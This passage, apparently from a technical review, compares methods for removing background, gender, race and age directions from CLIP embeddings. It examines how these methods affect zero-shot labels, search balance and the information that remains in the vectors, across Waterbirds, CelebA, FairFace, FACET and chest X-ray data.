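The prompts don't fully explain the differences, since *PRISM* and Lu and colleagues used nearly the same wording but started 4.5 points apart. The model weights may also differ. Lu and colleagues took theirs from OpenCLIP, a public collection that includes models with the same design but different training data, so "ViT-L/14" doesn't identify a single model. Preprocessing could also contribute, because CLIP takes images of a fixed size, and cropping a photo to fit can remove some of the background or part of the bird.

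Worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on training data. Sarridis and colleagues tested OpenCLIP models on UrbanCars, which also consists of objects pasted onto backgrounds. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Across all 194 models, training set size had a rank correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy.

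Model size had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones did 4.2 points worse on average, although the results were almost evenly split between gains and losses. They didn't test Waterbirds, but size didn't clearly help in the Waterbirds reruns either. The larger ViT-L/14 started 9 points below ViT-B/32 in Lu and colleagues' tests and level with it in Ye and colleagues' tests.

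Comparing results across papers is misleading when their starting accuracies differ. *PRISM* reports a gain of 32.4 points for Orth-Cali on ViT-L/14, which it calculates by subtracting its own starting accuracy, 36.4%, from the 68.8% that Chuang and colleagues reported. Chuang and colleagues started from 45.3%, so their gain was 23.5 points. *PRISM* calculates a gain of 8.9 points for Orth-Proj in the same way, but the 45.3% it lists for that method is the same as Chuang and colleagues' accuracy with no removal.

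Copying results can introduce further errors. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' table of earlier results largely matches Lu and colleagues', but it lists RoboShot on ResNet-50 with a worst-group accuracy of 69.6% and an average of 96.1%. Lu and colleagues reported 26.6% and 69.1%. The later table also gives a gap of 42.45 points, which fits only the original numbers. RoboShot made this model worse, but the later table makes it look like a large improvement.

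The safest comparison is therefore between accuracies before and after removal in the same paper, with the same weights and class prompts. Even then, the size of the change applies only to that setup.

### Does the word "waterbird" bring in the background?

Some of the classifier's response to scenery may come from the words "water" and "land" in the class names. If so, removing a text direction for water would undo an effect of the chosen class names.

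*PRISM* used CLIP to classify written descriptions of different bird species in various places as "waterbird" or "landbird", based on the descriptions' text vectors. When the place suited the bird, the accuracies were 100% and 96.8%. When it didn't, as in "a mallard in a forest", they were only 33.1% and 41.9%, so CLIP usually chose the label that matched the place.

The experiment compares text only with text, so it can't show how strongly CLIP associates the class names with scenery in photographs. It also can't separate the effect of the word "water" from that of what CLIP has learned about waterbirds, because captions that mention waterbirds probably often mention lakes or the sea too. CLIP also associates camels with deserts, so it can link two names that don't share a word.

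Lu and colleagues also found that naming the background in class prompts can help one CLIP model and hurt another. They replaced the two class prompts with four that named both the bird and the background, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background", so that every group had a suitable prompt, including those where the bird and background conflict. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.4% to 49.8% on ResNet-50 but fell from 31.9% to 10.4% on ViT-L/14.

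A better test would replace the original class names with species names. Each class in Waterbirds is a collection of species, so a researcher could average the text vectors of prompts such as "a photo of a puffin" and "a photo of a mallard" for one class, and do the same with landbird species for the other. The researcher could then remove the same background direction from the same image vectors. If w·v became much smaller and fewer labels changed, the original class names would be responsible for much of the effect. If the labels still changed about as often, the link would more likely come from the birds' usual habitats. The researcher would also need to check each group, since the new prompts could change the overall lean towards "landbird".

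Sarridis and colleagues used car types as class names on UrbanCars for a similar reason, and some models still did badly. Avoiding background words in the prompts therefore doesn't guarantee good accuracy in every group, although a low score could also occur because a model tends to predict one type of car overall.

If the class name causes part of the effect on Waterbirds, the classifier still relies on the background, because w responds to it whatever the reason. But the result would then be weaker evidence about CLIP's other classifiers. For example, removing the same direction might change predictions much less when CLIP is asked to tell puffins from sparrows.

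## Does removing gender, race or age directions change predictions and search results?

Removing gender directions changes some of CLIP's hair-colour labels and the mix of people in its search results, but not always for the better. Directions computed from images reduced imbalances more consistently than those computed from prompts, which gave mixed results. The hair-colour tests help show whether a label relies on gender. Most results on search and occupations are mainly evidence about fairness, because results can become more equal across groups for reasons other than less reliance on gender.

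### Blond hair in CelebA

Chuang and colleagues removed gender directions derived from six prompts and measured how well CLIP classified hair as blond or dark. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses.

| Model | Before removal | Orth-Proj | Orth-Cali |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | 75.9% (82.3%) | 61.4% (86.4%) | 82.2% (84.4%) |
| **ViT-L/14** | 72.8% (87.6%) | 71.1% (87.0%) | 76.1% (86.2%) |

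Plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy on both models, and calibration raised it. If CLIP treats a female appearance as evidence of blond hair, removing the gender direction should raise accuracy for blond men and dark-haired women and lower it for blond women and dark-haired men, whose apparent gender had helped CLIP classify their hair correctly. How to interpret a drop in worst-group accuracy therefore depends on which group was worst.

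Chuang and colleagues don't name that group, but their figures imply that it is blond women. The test split has 180 blond men, so 110 correct labels would give an accuracy of 61.1% and 111 would give 61.7%, which rules them out as the group with 61.4% for ResNet-50. The dark-haired groups each make up roughly 40% of the photos, so an error rate of 38.6% in either one would have pulled the average below 86.4%.

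Their accuracy fell from at least 75.9% to 61.4%, so at least 14.5% of their labels changed. Average accuracy still rose, so accuracy for dark-haired people must have improved. Plain projection changed labels from "blond" to "dark".

If the classifier relies less on gender after the projection, its accuracy for blond women should fall, so a drop in worst-group accuracy can be evidence that it was using gender. But accuracy would also drop if the projection removed information about hair colour or shifted every margin towards "dark". Accuracy for blond men would help to distinguish these explanations, because it should rise only if the projection mainly removes gender's influence.

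*PRISM* reports a similar fall on ResNet-50. PRISM-mini, which uses the Orth-Proj formula, lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.5 points to 70.3%. That figure isn't a multiple of 1/180 either. The full method, which also pushes the classes apart, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.3%.

On ViT-L/14, all three of Chuang and colleagues' figures are consistent with the group being blond men, with 131 correct labels before removal, 128 after Orth-Proj and 137 after Orth-Cali. The net loss of three labels after Orth-Proj could easily be chance, so the results for this model don't show that plain projection did any harm.

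Calibration probably did better because its prompt pairs name the hair colour. On ResNet-50, calibration without the initial projection reached 81.6%, close to the 82.2% for both steps together. Chuang and colleagues suggest that gender is easier to describe in prompts than backgrounds are, which would explain why calibration alone worked well here but not on Waterbirds.

### Why did projection help in a later test?

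In *WRING Out the Bias*, Gerych and colleagues found that projecting out gender raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA hair colour from 72.78% to 78.89%. They don't state which CLIP model or which kind of direction they used for this result.

The model was probably ViT-L/14, because it is one of three models in the paper's other experiments and the starting accuracy matches the 72.8% that Chuang and colleagues report for it. The worst group was almost certainly the 180 blond men both before and after projection, since 72.78% is 131 out of 180 and 78.89% is 142 out of 180. If both papers did use ViT-L/14, a difference in backbone can't explain why projection lowered the number of correct labels from 131 to 128 in Chuang and colleagues' paper but raised it from 131 to 142 in this one.

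The directions are a more likely explanation. Gerych and colleagues describe two ways of finding them:

- **From text:** they average the vectors of about 60 prompts for each gender, such as "A man with a beard is smiling", after subtracting the vectors of neutral prompts.
- **From images:** they average the vectors of labelled photographs of each gender.

Either would differ from Chuang and colleagues' directions, which come from whole prompts. In Gerych and colleagues' search tests, image directions reduced gender and race imbalances far more than text directions did. The group may also have used image directions for hair colour, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

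Image averages can also pick up hair colour, because 24.2% of women in CelebA's training split are blond, compared with 2.0% of men. By the same reasoning as for Waterbirds, the difference between the average vectors for women and men includes 0.22 of the hair-colour difference. The figure for Waterbirds was 0.84, so the gender direction should contain much less of the core feature.

The gain of 11 labels is unlikely to be chance. Even if 30 of the 180 labels had changed at random, the net difference would typically be only about √30, or 5.5. A general shift towards "blond" could also help blond men, but it would mislabel more of the dark-haired people, who make up about 85% of the faces. If the gaps Gerych and colleagues report are average minus worst-group accuracy, as is usual, average accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.8%. That rise fits reduced reliance on gender better than a general shift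 alone.

The AUC (area under the curve) can also rule out a general shift, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen blond face has a higher margin than a randomly chosen dark-haired one, so adding a constant to every margin can't change it. *BendVLM* (Gerych, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali both raised the worst group's AUC for hair colour, so removing the directions must have changed how the faces ranked.

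If the AUC compares only people of the same gender, adding the same amount to every woman's score can't explain the improvement either. People of the same gender must then differ along the removed directions, perhaps because of hair length or make-up, in ways that had made the classifier less accurate.

### Image search on FairFace

The usual score for the mix of people in FairFace search results is *MaxSkew*, which compares each group's share of the top k images with an equal share:

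MaxSkew@k = max over groups a of ln(rₐ,ₖ / (1/|A|)).

Here rₐ,ₖ is group a's share of the top k and |A| is the number of groups. The score is 0 if all groups have equal shares. If the top results are 60% women and 40% men, the score is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18. The maximum is 0.69 for two genders and 1.95 for seven race groups, so scores for different attributes aren't comparable.

Chuang and colleagues used ten queries of the form "A photo of a [concept] person", with concepts such as "good", "evil", "smart" and "criminal". They computed MaxSkew on the top 1,000 images for each query and averaged the results.

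| Attribute and model | Before removal | Orth-Proj | Orth-Cali |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender, ViT-B/32** | 0.206 | 0.146 | 0.102 |
| **Gender, ViT-L/14** | 0.206 | 0.349 | 0.200 |
| **Race, ViT-B/32** | 0.743 | 0.755 | 0.638 |
| **Race, ViT-L/14** | 0.768 | 0.605 | 0.461 |
| **Age, ViT-B/32** | 0.797 | 0.635 | 0.641 |
| **Age, ViT-L/14** | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.662 |

A gender skew of 0.206 means that about 61% of the results show the more common gender. Orth-Proj lowered this share to about 58% on ViT-B/32 but raised it to about 71% on ViT-L/14. Orth-Cali lowered the skew in all six rows, although the change for gender on ViT-L/14 was tiny.

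The age figures need some caution because MaxSkew measures deviation from equal shares. FairFace's age bands differ in size, so even a random selection of its images would have some skew.

Removing the directions defined by gender prompts can increase gender skew, because those directions may capture only part of the difference between men's and women's photographs. Suppose they lower men's average score by 0.010 relative to women's, while the rest of the query vector raises it by 0.015. Men's average score is then 0.005 higher than women's before removal and 0.015 higher after it. An increase in skew still shows that the ranking depended on the removed directions.

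In *BendVLM*, Gerych and colleagues prove that making a query orthogonal to an attribute's text directions doesn't guarantee equal similarity to each group's images. In their example, the query "doctor" was closer to photographs of male doctors than to those of female doctors by 0.10. Removing a gender direction computed for that query reduced the difference to 0.05. Their method then adjusts the query using labelled photographs until the difference is zero.

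Image directions come closer to this goal. In *WRING Out the Bias*, Gerych and colleagues measured *demographic parity* in search, which requires each group's share of the top results to match its share of the whole collection. They report the largest deviation for any group. On FairFace, they removed gender or race directions from three models and tested words about appearance, behaviour and media portrayal. Across the 18 combinations of model, attribute and word category, the average deviation ranged from 5.0 to 11.9 percentage points before removal and from 2.0 to 2.6 points after projecting out image directions.

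A random selection of 1,000 images from two groups of equal size would typically deviate by about one point, so projection left little imbalance. For individual words such as "attractive" and "elegant", photographs of men and women almost always had nearly the same score distribution after projection.

Text directions did much worse than image directions. Averaged over several datasets, they reduced the deviation only from 16.7 to 15.0 points on ViT-L/14 and increased it from 13.5 to 16.1 on ViT-B/32, while image directions brought it below 5 points on both. For gender, Chuang and colleagues found the opposite pattern across the two models. Text directions improved results on ViT-B/32 and worsened them on ViT-L/14, so model size doesn't determine whether text directions work.

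### A balanced ranking is not a changed label

*From Global to Local* (2025) uses MaxSkew to measure how strongly a model associates people from particular groups with text descriptions. If removing a gender direction changes a ranking, the scores depended on that direction. A more balanced result alone doesn't show this dependence, because a search engine could make the gender skew zero without changing any scores by showing the 500 highest-scoring men and the 500 highest-scoring women.

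A zero-shot label may not depend on gender even when the scores behind it do. Suppose the queries "a smart person" and "a dumb person" both score men 0.02 higher than women. Both searches will favour men, but a classifier that chooses between "smart" and "dumb" subtracts one score from the other, so the 0.02 cancels. Removing gender would then rebalance both searches and leave every label the same. The FairFace results are for individual queries, so they aren't evidence about whether zero-shot labels would change.

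FairFace also can't be used to test whether debiasing makes a search less accurate, because there is no correct set of photographs of smart people. Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*. On ViT-L/14, Orth-Proj lowered gender skew from 0.203 to 0.141, but the share of searches with the correct photo in the top five fell from 91.0% to 84.4%. Their own method lowered the skew to 0.118 and the share to 90.4%.

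Unlike Orth-Proj, their method removes the differences between prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which preserves the content the prompts share. It also removes only part of the component along those differences, because its formula balances the remaining gender component against the change to the original vector. When the component is small, the formula keeps about 38% of it.

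Lian and colleagues apply this to both images and texts, and argue that debiasing both is necessary. In a test on CelebA, treating both reduced unfairness more than treating either one alone, possibly because the method removes only part of the gender component. If both vectors keep 38% of the same gender component, its contribution to their dot product falls to about 15% of the original (0.38 × 0.38), compared with 38% when only one is treated. A complete orthogonal projection would remove the whole contribution even if applied to only one side.

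### Occupations in FACET

FACET contains photographs of people in varied settings, labelled by occupation, gender, skin tone and age. It can be used to test CLIP on a real classification task, identifying people's occupations. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao and colleagues used a version with 52 occupations. They removed five gender directions found with INLP and restored a constant component, as described earlier. Lian and colleagues tested prompt-based methods on ViT-L/14.

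Zhao and colleagues measure accuracy as the share of correct labels, while Lian and colleagues use macro F1. For each occupation, F1 combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's predictions for that occupation that are right. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across occupations. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Model and method | Accuracy or F1, before → after | Gender gap, before → after |
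|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50, Zhao and colleagues** | 51.9% → 51.4% | 11.1 → 9.6 |
| **ViT-B/32, Zhao and colleagues** | 52.2% → 51.3% | 11.6 → 9.9 |
| **ViT-L/14, Orth-Proj** | 70.8% → 68.6% | 8.9 → 9.0 |
| **ViT-L/14, Orth-Cali** | 70.8% → 69.3% | 8.9 → 9.2 |
| **ViT-L/14, PRISM-mini** | 70.8% → 69.2% | 8.9 → 8.6 |
| **ViT-L/14, Lian and colleagues** | 70.8% → 70.7% | 8.9 → 8.3 |

Lian and colleagues' gap measures *equal opportunity*. For each occupation, they compare the shares of men and women in it whom CLIP labels correctly, then average the differences. Zhao and colleagues say they measure demographic parity, which for a classifier means that men and women receive each label at the same rate, whatever their true occupation.

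However, their published formula can't produce the figures they report. Each person receives one label, so the differences between men's and women's label rates add up to at most 200 percentage points across the 52 occupations. That is an average of 3.8 points per occupation, well below the reported 11. They probably compared accuracy within each occupation, as Lian and colleagues did, which would also explain why the gaps in the two papers are similar.

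Removing image-derived gender directions reduced this gap by about 14% on both of Zhao and colleagues' CLIP models and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Projection without the restored constant gave almost the same gaps, 9.6 and 9.9 points, but accuracy fell to 50.2% on ResNet-50 and 51.0% on ViT-B/32. The projection therefore narrowed the gap, and restoring the constant kept accuracy from falling further.

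Removing gender directions narrowed the gap between men's and women's accuracy, which is some evidence that occupation predictions depend on gender. But about 86% of the gap remained. Some of that may come from gender information outside the five removed directions, since new probes on FairFace could still partly detect gender. The rest could come from other differences between the photographs of men and women. For example, if male nurses are photographed in uniform less often than female nurses, a classifier that relies only on uniforms will recognise a smaller share of the men.

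The average also does not show how large the gender gap is for some occupations. In Lian and colleagues' test, the largest gap in CLIP's accuracy between genders for a single occupation was 49.8 points. Their method reduced the largest gap only to 47.5 points, and Orth-Proj increased it slightly to 50.2.

Removing the same directions can improve one fairness measure and worsen another. For hair colour in CelebA, Lian and colleagues compared four groups defined by both gender and age. With Orth-Proj, the largest difference between groups, averaged over the two hair colours, rose from 25.1 to 26.0 points. The average difference between groups, taken for the hair colour where it was greater, fell from 45.0 to 42.1 points. F1 also fell, from 54.0% to 49.3%, so the predicted labels clearly changed.

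### When the label depends on the attribute

Demographic attributes are harder to separate from the label than backgrounds are. *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) distinguishes *spurious correlations*, where the label and the attribute occur together in the data but are independent in reality, from *intrinsic dependences*, where they are related in reality.

They treat the link between hair colour and sex as a spurious correlation, and the link between high cheekbones and sex as an intrinsic dependence, reasoning that men typically have higher cheekbones. The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. Women in CelebA may really be blond more often than men, for instance because they dye their hair more often. Sex still doesn't determine hair colour, but the choice of photographs in the dataset may not fully explain the association.

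If the label and the attribute are related, a classifier may have to make mistakes to satisfy demographic parity. A perfect classifier would label 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men in CelebA's training split as blond. It would violate parity by 22 points, but its equal-opportunity gap would be zero because it recognises every blond person. Lowering the parity gap would make this classifier less accurate, even though it doesn't use gender to decide.

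A classifier can have a small equal opportunity gap because it is inaccurate, since random guessing produces no gap. For high cheekbones, Dehdashtian and colleagues report a gap of only 2.8 points for zero-shot ViT-L/14, but its average accuracy was 48.8%, about the same as guessing. A linear probe trained on the same features reached 84.8% accuracy with a gap of 14.0 points. The small zero-shot gap is therefore poor evidence that the classifier predicts high cheekbones without using sex.

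In some tasks, the attribute is the label, so removing it would destroy the information the task needs. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested one such task, identifying gender from photographs of the area around the eyes. The results show how much a constant shift in the scores can affect each group's accuracy. With the usual cut-off at zero, accuracy for women was between 34% and 55%, depending on the prompt, while accuracy for men was about 98%. Choosing a new cut-off from training images raised accuracy for women to 77–88% and lowered it for men to 76–83%. The features stayed the same, so even a very large change in accuracy by gender needn't come from removing gender information.

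*SANER* (2024) points out that projection removes gender even when the user asks for it, as in "A photo of a female doctor". *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) therefore decides for each query whether to debias. On FACET, it reduced gender skew more than earlier methods, but its gains for age were limited. The paper suggests that gender shows in several cues, including hairstyle and clothing, while age depends on fine facial details that are hard to see from a distance. So if removing an age direction changes little, the reason could be that the direction captured age poorly rather than that CLIP ignores age.

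The attribute labels are also less certain than the background labels, because FairFace's labels are strangers' judgements. Chuang and colleagues note that gender and race are complex social constructs, and that they used binary gender and fixed race categories mainly because existing benchmarks do. People with more than one racial identity don't fit into a single category. Random labelling errors make differences between groups look smaller, and consistent errors can tilt the estimated direction towards whatever misled the labellers.

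CelebA has no race labels, so Gerych and colleagues used CLIP's own zero-shot guesses of "white" or "black". Their race results on CelebA are therefore partly circular, because a direction computed from those guesses reflects what CLIP associates with the two words. If CLIP confuses skin tone with lighting, removing the direction may change how dark and bright photographs rank, and this will look like a change in racial balance when measured with the same guesses.

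## What does a projection leave behind, and what else does it change?

Linear erasure hides an attribute from linear probes, but a small neural network can still recover most of it. Erasure can also distort the label information in the vectors and change how strongly they are associated with other attributes. Because a zero-shot classifier is linear in the vectors, these side effects usually affect its predictions more than the leftover information does.

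### What a neural network can still read

LEACE gives the attribute groups the same average vector, but the groups can still differ in other ways. Suppose one coordinate is always 0 for photos with land backgrounds and is +1 or −1 equally often for photos with water backgrounds. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor does better than a constant guess, but squaring the coordinate always gives 0 for land and 1 for water.

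*Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports how much of this information survives in real features. The researchers chose 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, and in each pair used one as the label and erased the other. They took features from four frozen encoders, CLIP's ViT-B/32, SigLIP (another image-text model), and DINOv2 and MAE (both trained on images without captions). They fitted LEACE on one set of people, trained new classifiers on a second set and tested those classifiers on a third.

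The table gives the AUC for detecting the erased attribute, where chance is 0.5. Each figure is an average over the 85 pairs, and the ranges cover the four encoders.

| Classifier | Tested on | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear probe** | the photos used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| **Linear probe** | new photos | 0.54–0.55 |
| **Small neural network** | new photos | 0.86–0.90 |

The mathematics guarantees the first result, so that result provides no evidence about new photos. The network had only two hidden layers. When the researchers compared only faces with the same label, the better of the two classifiers still scored 0.90 on CLIP features after LEACE, keeping 96% of its original advantage over chance.

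Linear probes do slightly better than chance on new photos because LEACE estimates the group averages from a sample. In features rescaled to equal variance, the squared difference left between the true averages is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of photos used for fitting and p is the share with the attribute. With 768 features, about 93,000 faces and an attribute that half of them have, this is 0.033, which allows an AUC of at most about 0.55. For an eraser fitted on the 4,795 Waterbirds training photos, 26% of which have water backgrounds, it is 0.83, and the rough ceiling rises to 0.74. LEACE would therefore hide backgrounds much less reliably in new Waterbirds photos.

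Some methods also aim to hide attributes from nonlinear classifiers. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces one called LEOPARD, which almost completely erased gender from a set of word vectors. Recovering the attribute became harder as LEOPARD kept fewer dimensions, so thorough erasure may also discard much unrelated information.

### A linear score with a cut-off

The neural network's results overstate what a zero-shot classifier could use, because the network can combine 768 features in any way, while a two-class zero-shot label depends on a single number, w·x. LEACE makes the average of w·x the same for both backgrounds, at least in the photos used for fitting.

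Photos on land and water can have the same average margin after erasure and still get the label "waterbird" at different rates, because the label depends on which side of zero each photo's margin falls. Suppose the average margin is −0.01 on both backgrounds, but the standard deviation is 0.01 on land and 0.02 on water. If the margins follow a normal distribution, 16% of the photos on land and 31% of those on water will get the label "waterbird".

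With three or more classes, the predicted labels can even reveal the background perfectly. In the earlier example, one coordinate is 0 for land and +1 or −1 for water. If a second coordinate is 1 for every photo and the three class vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.5), every land photo scores highest for the third class and every water photo scores highest for one of the other two. Linear guardedness is therefore a weaker guarantee for a task such as FACET's 52 occupations than for a choice between two labels.

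The CLIP results, including the AUC of 0.90, also come from features taken before CLIP's final linear map into the space it shares with text, rather than from the vectors that CLIP compares with prompts. For ViT-B/32, that map reduces 768 numbers to 512, which may discard some of the attribute information. Group averages that are equal before the map stay equal after it, but they may differ once each vector is divided by its length.

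### The part borrowed from the label

LEACE removes the covariance between the features and the attribute. When the attribute and the label go together, some of that covariance comes from the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* separates the two sources:

c = (1 − q)c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

For Waterbirds, the symbols mean the following:

- **c** is the covariance between the features and a water background.
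- **c₀ and c₁** are the same covariance among landbirds only and among waterbirds only.
- **q** is the share of photos that show waterbirds.
- **ρ₀ and ρ₁** are the shares of landbirds and waterbirds that have water backgrounds.
- **μ₀ and μ₁** are the mean vectors of landbirds and waterbirds.

The first two terms are the *within-label part*, which compares the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. The last term comes from the label. It can be large even if the features contain no information about backgrounds, as long as the two kinds of bird have different mean vectors and appear on water at different rates.

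In the Waterbirds training split, q is 0.23, ρ₀ is 0.05 and ρ₁ is 0.95. Suppose the bird changes the vector by b, the background changes it by g, and the two changes add. The within-label part is then 0.05g and the borrowed part is 0.16b + 0.14g. All of the bird signal in c and three quarters of the background signal therefore come from the correlation between background and label.

In this split, a linear score that separates the birds and ignores the background has a higher average on water than on land. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so any linear score on the erased features must either fail to separate the birds on average or depend on the background.

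SPLINCE, the variant that also preserves the covariance with the label, has the same problem. Because the overall averages still have to match, some dependence on the attribute must remain among examples with the same label. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), which introduced the method, reports that it tended to preserve accuracy better than other erasers on biographies labelled by occupation when gender and occupation were strongly associated.

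For a two-valued attribute, a linear classifier retrained on the erased features without a weight penalty makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. Zero-shot classification keeps its weights fixed, so its predictions could differ between the two erasers.

### An eraser fitted on the Waterbirds training split

Suppose a zero-shot classifier ignores the background. Its average margin is 0.5 for waterbirds and −0.5 for landbirds, whatever is behind them. Suppose also that the features contain a clear linear signal for the background, separate from the bird.

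The average vectors for water and land differ by g + 0.84b, so their average margins differ by 0.84. To remove this difference without changing the overall average, LEACE lowers the average margin on water by 0.62 and raises the average margin on land by 0.22. The last column shows the result for TC-LEACE, which removes only the within-label part.

| Group | Original average margin | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
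|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbird on land** | −0.50 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| **Waterbird on land** | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| **Landbird on water** | −0.50 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| **Waterbird on water** | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.50 |

After LEACE, the average waterbird on water has a negative margin, so most of that group would probably get the wrong label. Many labels would change even though the original classifier never used the background. Accuracy would rise for waterbirds on land, which is usually the worst group for zero-shot CLIP. A researcher could mistake that gain for evidence that LEACE had removed a reliance on backgrounds. Most of the published Waterbirds tests avoid this error because they derive their directions from prompts or separate background photos.

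The effect on ranking depends on which groups are compared. Suppose the AUC for telling waterbirds from landbirds on the same background is 0.90 both before and after erasure. If the margins are normally distributed with equal spread, the formula in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* predicts an AUC of 0.58 for waterbirds on water against landbirds on land, and 0.99 for waterbirds on land against landbirds on water.

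The researchers found the same kind of reversal in 19,237 chest X-rays. The label was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of those without. That 77-point difference is close to the 84 points in Waterbirds.

The experiment used RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, with a new linear probe for pneumothorax trained after each erasure. The table compares patients with pneumothorax to patients with neither pneumothorax nor a tube.

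| AUC of the linear probe | Original | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pneumothorax with a tube** | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| **Pneumothorax without a tube** | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

A tube originally made pneumothorax easier to detect, but after LEACE it made detection harder. The linear probe's overall AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.73. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.02, so most of the information about the label remained in a nonlinear form, which wouldn't help a zero-shot classifier.

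### Erasing within each label

TC-LEACE avoids the reversal because it doesn't force the overall averages to match. In the X-ray test, the linear probe's overall AUC was 0.87 after TC-LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best classifier detected tubes about equally well after TC-LEACE and after LEACE, with an AUC of 0.77 for both.

On CelebA, TC-LEACE had an advantage over LEACE only for strongly associated label-attribute pairs. LEACE did the most harm when comparing faces that differed in both label and attribute. TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of that harm in the third of pairs with the strongest association, but did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest. The average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

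On Waterbirds, TC-LEACE would have to learn the effect of the background among waterbirds from only 56 waterbirds on land. In the X-ray data, the smallest group had about 100 images for fitting, and a linear classifier could detect tubes in that part of the data more easily after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

Fitting the eraser on the balanced validation split would remove the borrowed part, but that split has only 1,199 photos, which is few for estimating the covariances among 768 features. The difference between group averages can be computed without estimating covariances, so it may be the safer direction to remove.

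### Removing one attribute can remove another

The directions for different attributes can overlap even when the attributes aren't labels for the task. Zhao and colleagues removed ten directions for one attribute from FairFace vectors, then trained new linear probes for all three attributes. The table shows the probes' accuracy.

| Directions removed | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
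| **Ten for gender** | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| **Ten for race** | 68.3% | 19.1% | 47.5% |
| **Ten for age** | 55.5% | 30.8% | 29.6% |

Removing gender directions barely affected race or age, but removing age directions made gender harder to detect than removing gender directions did. If removing age directions changes a label, that label may have depended on gender rather than age.

The number of directions removed makes a large difference. With only five age directions removed, the gender probe still reached 94.0% and the race probe 69.6%. Later INLP classifiers have to rely on weaker cues. For age, these might include beards and make-up, which also differ between men and women.

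### How projection enlarges other associations

Projection can strengthen an association with another attribute even if that attribute's directions don't overlap with the removed ones. Gerych and colleagues attribute this to projection shortening the vector. Let q be a search query's unit-length text vector, and let q_A be its component in the removed directions. Let d₁ and d₂ be unit vectors for two values of another attribute, such as the dog breeds labrador and pit bull. Before projection, the query's association with labradors over pit bulls is q·(d₁ − d₂).

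After the projection, the query is q − q_A. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an association of

[q·(d₁ − d₂) − q_A·(d₁ − d₂)] / |q − q_A|.

If the breed directions are perpendicular to the removed directions, the second term is zero. The association then grows by a factor of |q| / |q − q_A|, which is greater than 1 whenever the projection removes any part of q.

Suppose the unit vector for "a loyal dog" has a component of length 0.6 in the background directions. Removing it leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, which is then multiplied by 1/0.8 = 1.25 to restore unit length. If the removed component contributed nothing to an association of 0.10 with labradors, that association grows to 0.125. If it contributed 0.04, the association falls to (0.10 − 0.04)/0.8 = 0.075. If it contributed −0.04, the association grows to 0.175.

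The same lengths show how far the query has moved. Lian and colleagues measure this distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors. The distance is 0.2 here. In their analysis, full projection is one extreme of a trade-off, because it removes the attribute completely but moves the vector the furthest.

### When does the rescaling matter?

The rescaling factor matters when a system compares a similarity with a fixed threshold. Suppose a filter flags photos that score above 0.28 for some query. A photo with no component in the removed directions scores 0.24 before the projection and 0.24 × 1.25 = 0.30 after it, so the filter now flags it. Without the rescaling, its score would stay at 0.24.

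In a zero-shot classifier, rescaling two class vectors by the same factor makes the softmax probabilities more extreme but doesn't change any labels. Labels can change only if the factors differ. Rescaling a query can't change how the images rank.

However, Gerych and colleagues measure such rankings in their main experiments. They remove one attribute and check how the mix of another changes among the top search results. Any change they found must have a cause other than the factor.

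Projecting out gender can also change the racial balance of the top results. This may happen because the two attributes overlap, which the second term of the formula captures, or because projection removes some of the variation between scores. Suppose two racial groups' average scores for a query differ by 0.010 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.020, so the difference is 0.50 standard deviations. If a gender component accounts for a quarter of the variance, removing it reduces the standard deviation to 0.0173, and the same difference becomes 0.58 standard deviations. The top results can therefore become more unbalanced by race even if each group's average score stays the same.

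### Experiments on faces, dogs and clothes

Gerych and colleagues ran their tests on four datasets. FairFace and CelebA provided gender and race, Spawrious provided dog breeds and backgrounds, and a set of fashion photos provided colour, season and gender. The queries for people used words such as "ambitious" and "elegant", and those for dogs described protective, friendly or dangerous behaviour.

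The table compares projection with WRING, the proposed alternative, using directions from images. Imbalance is the largest gap between a group's share of the top results and its share of the collection. The last two columns show the average relative change in imbalance for an attribute not targeted for removal.

| Model | Target imbalance before | After projection | After WRING | Other attribute, projection | Other attribute, WRING |
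|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-L/14** | 16.7 points | 4.8 | 4.8 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| **ViT-B/32** | 13.5 points | 4.7 | 4.5 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
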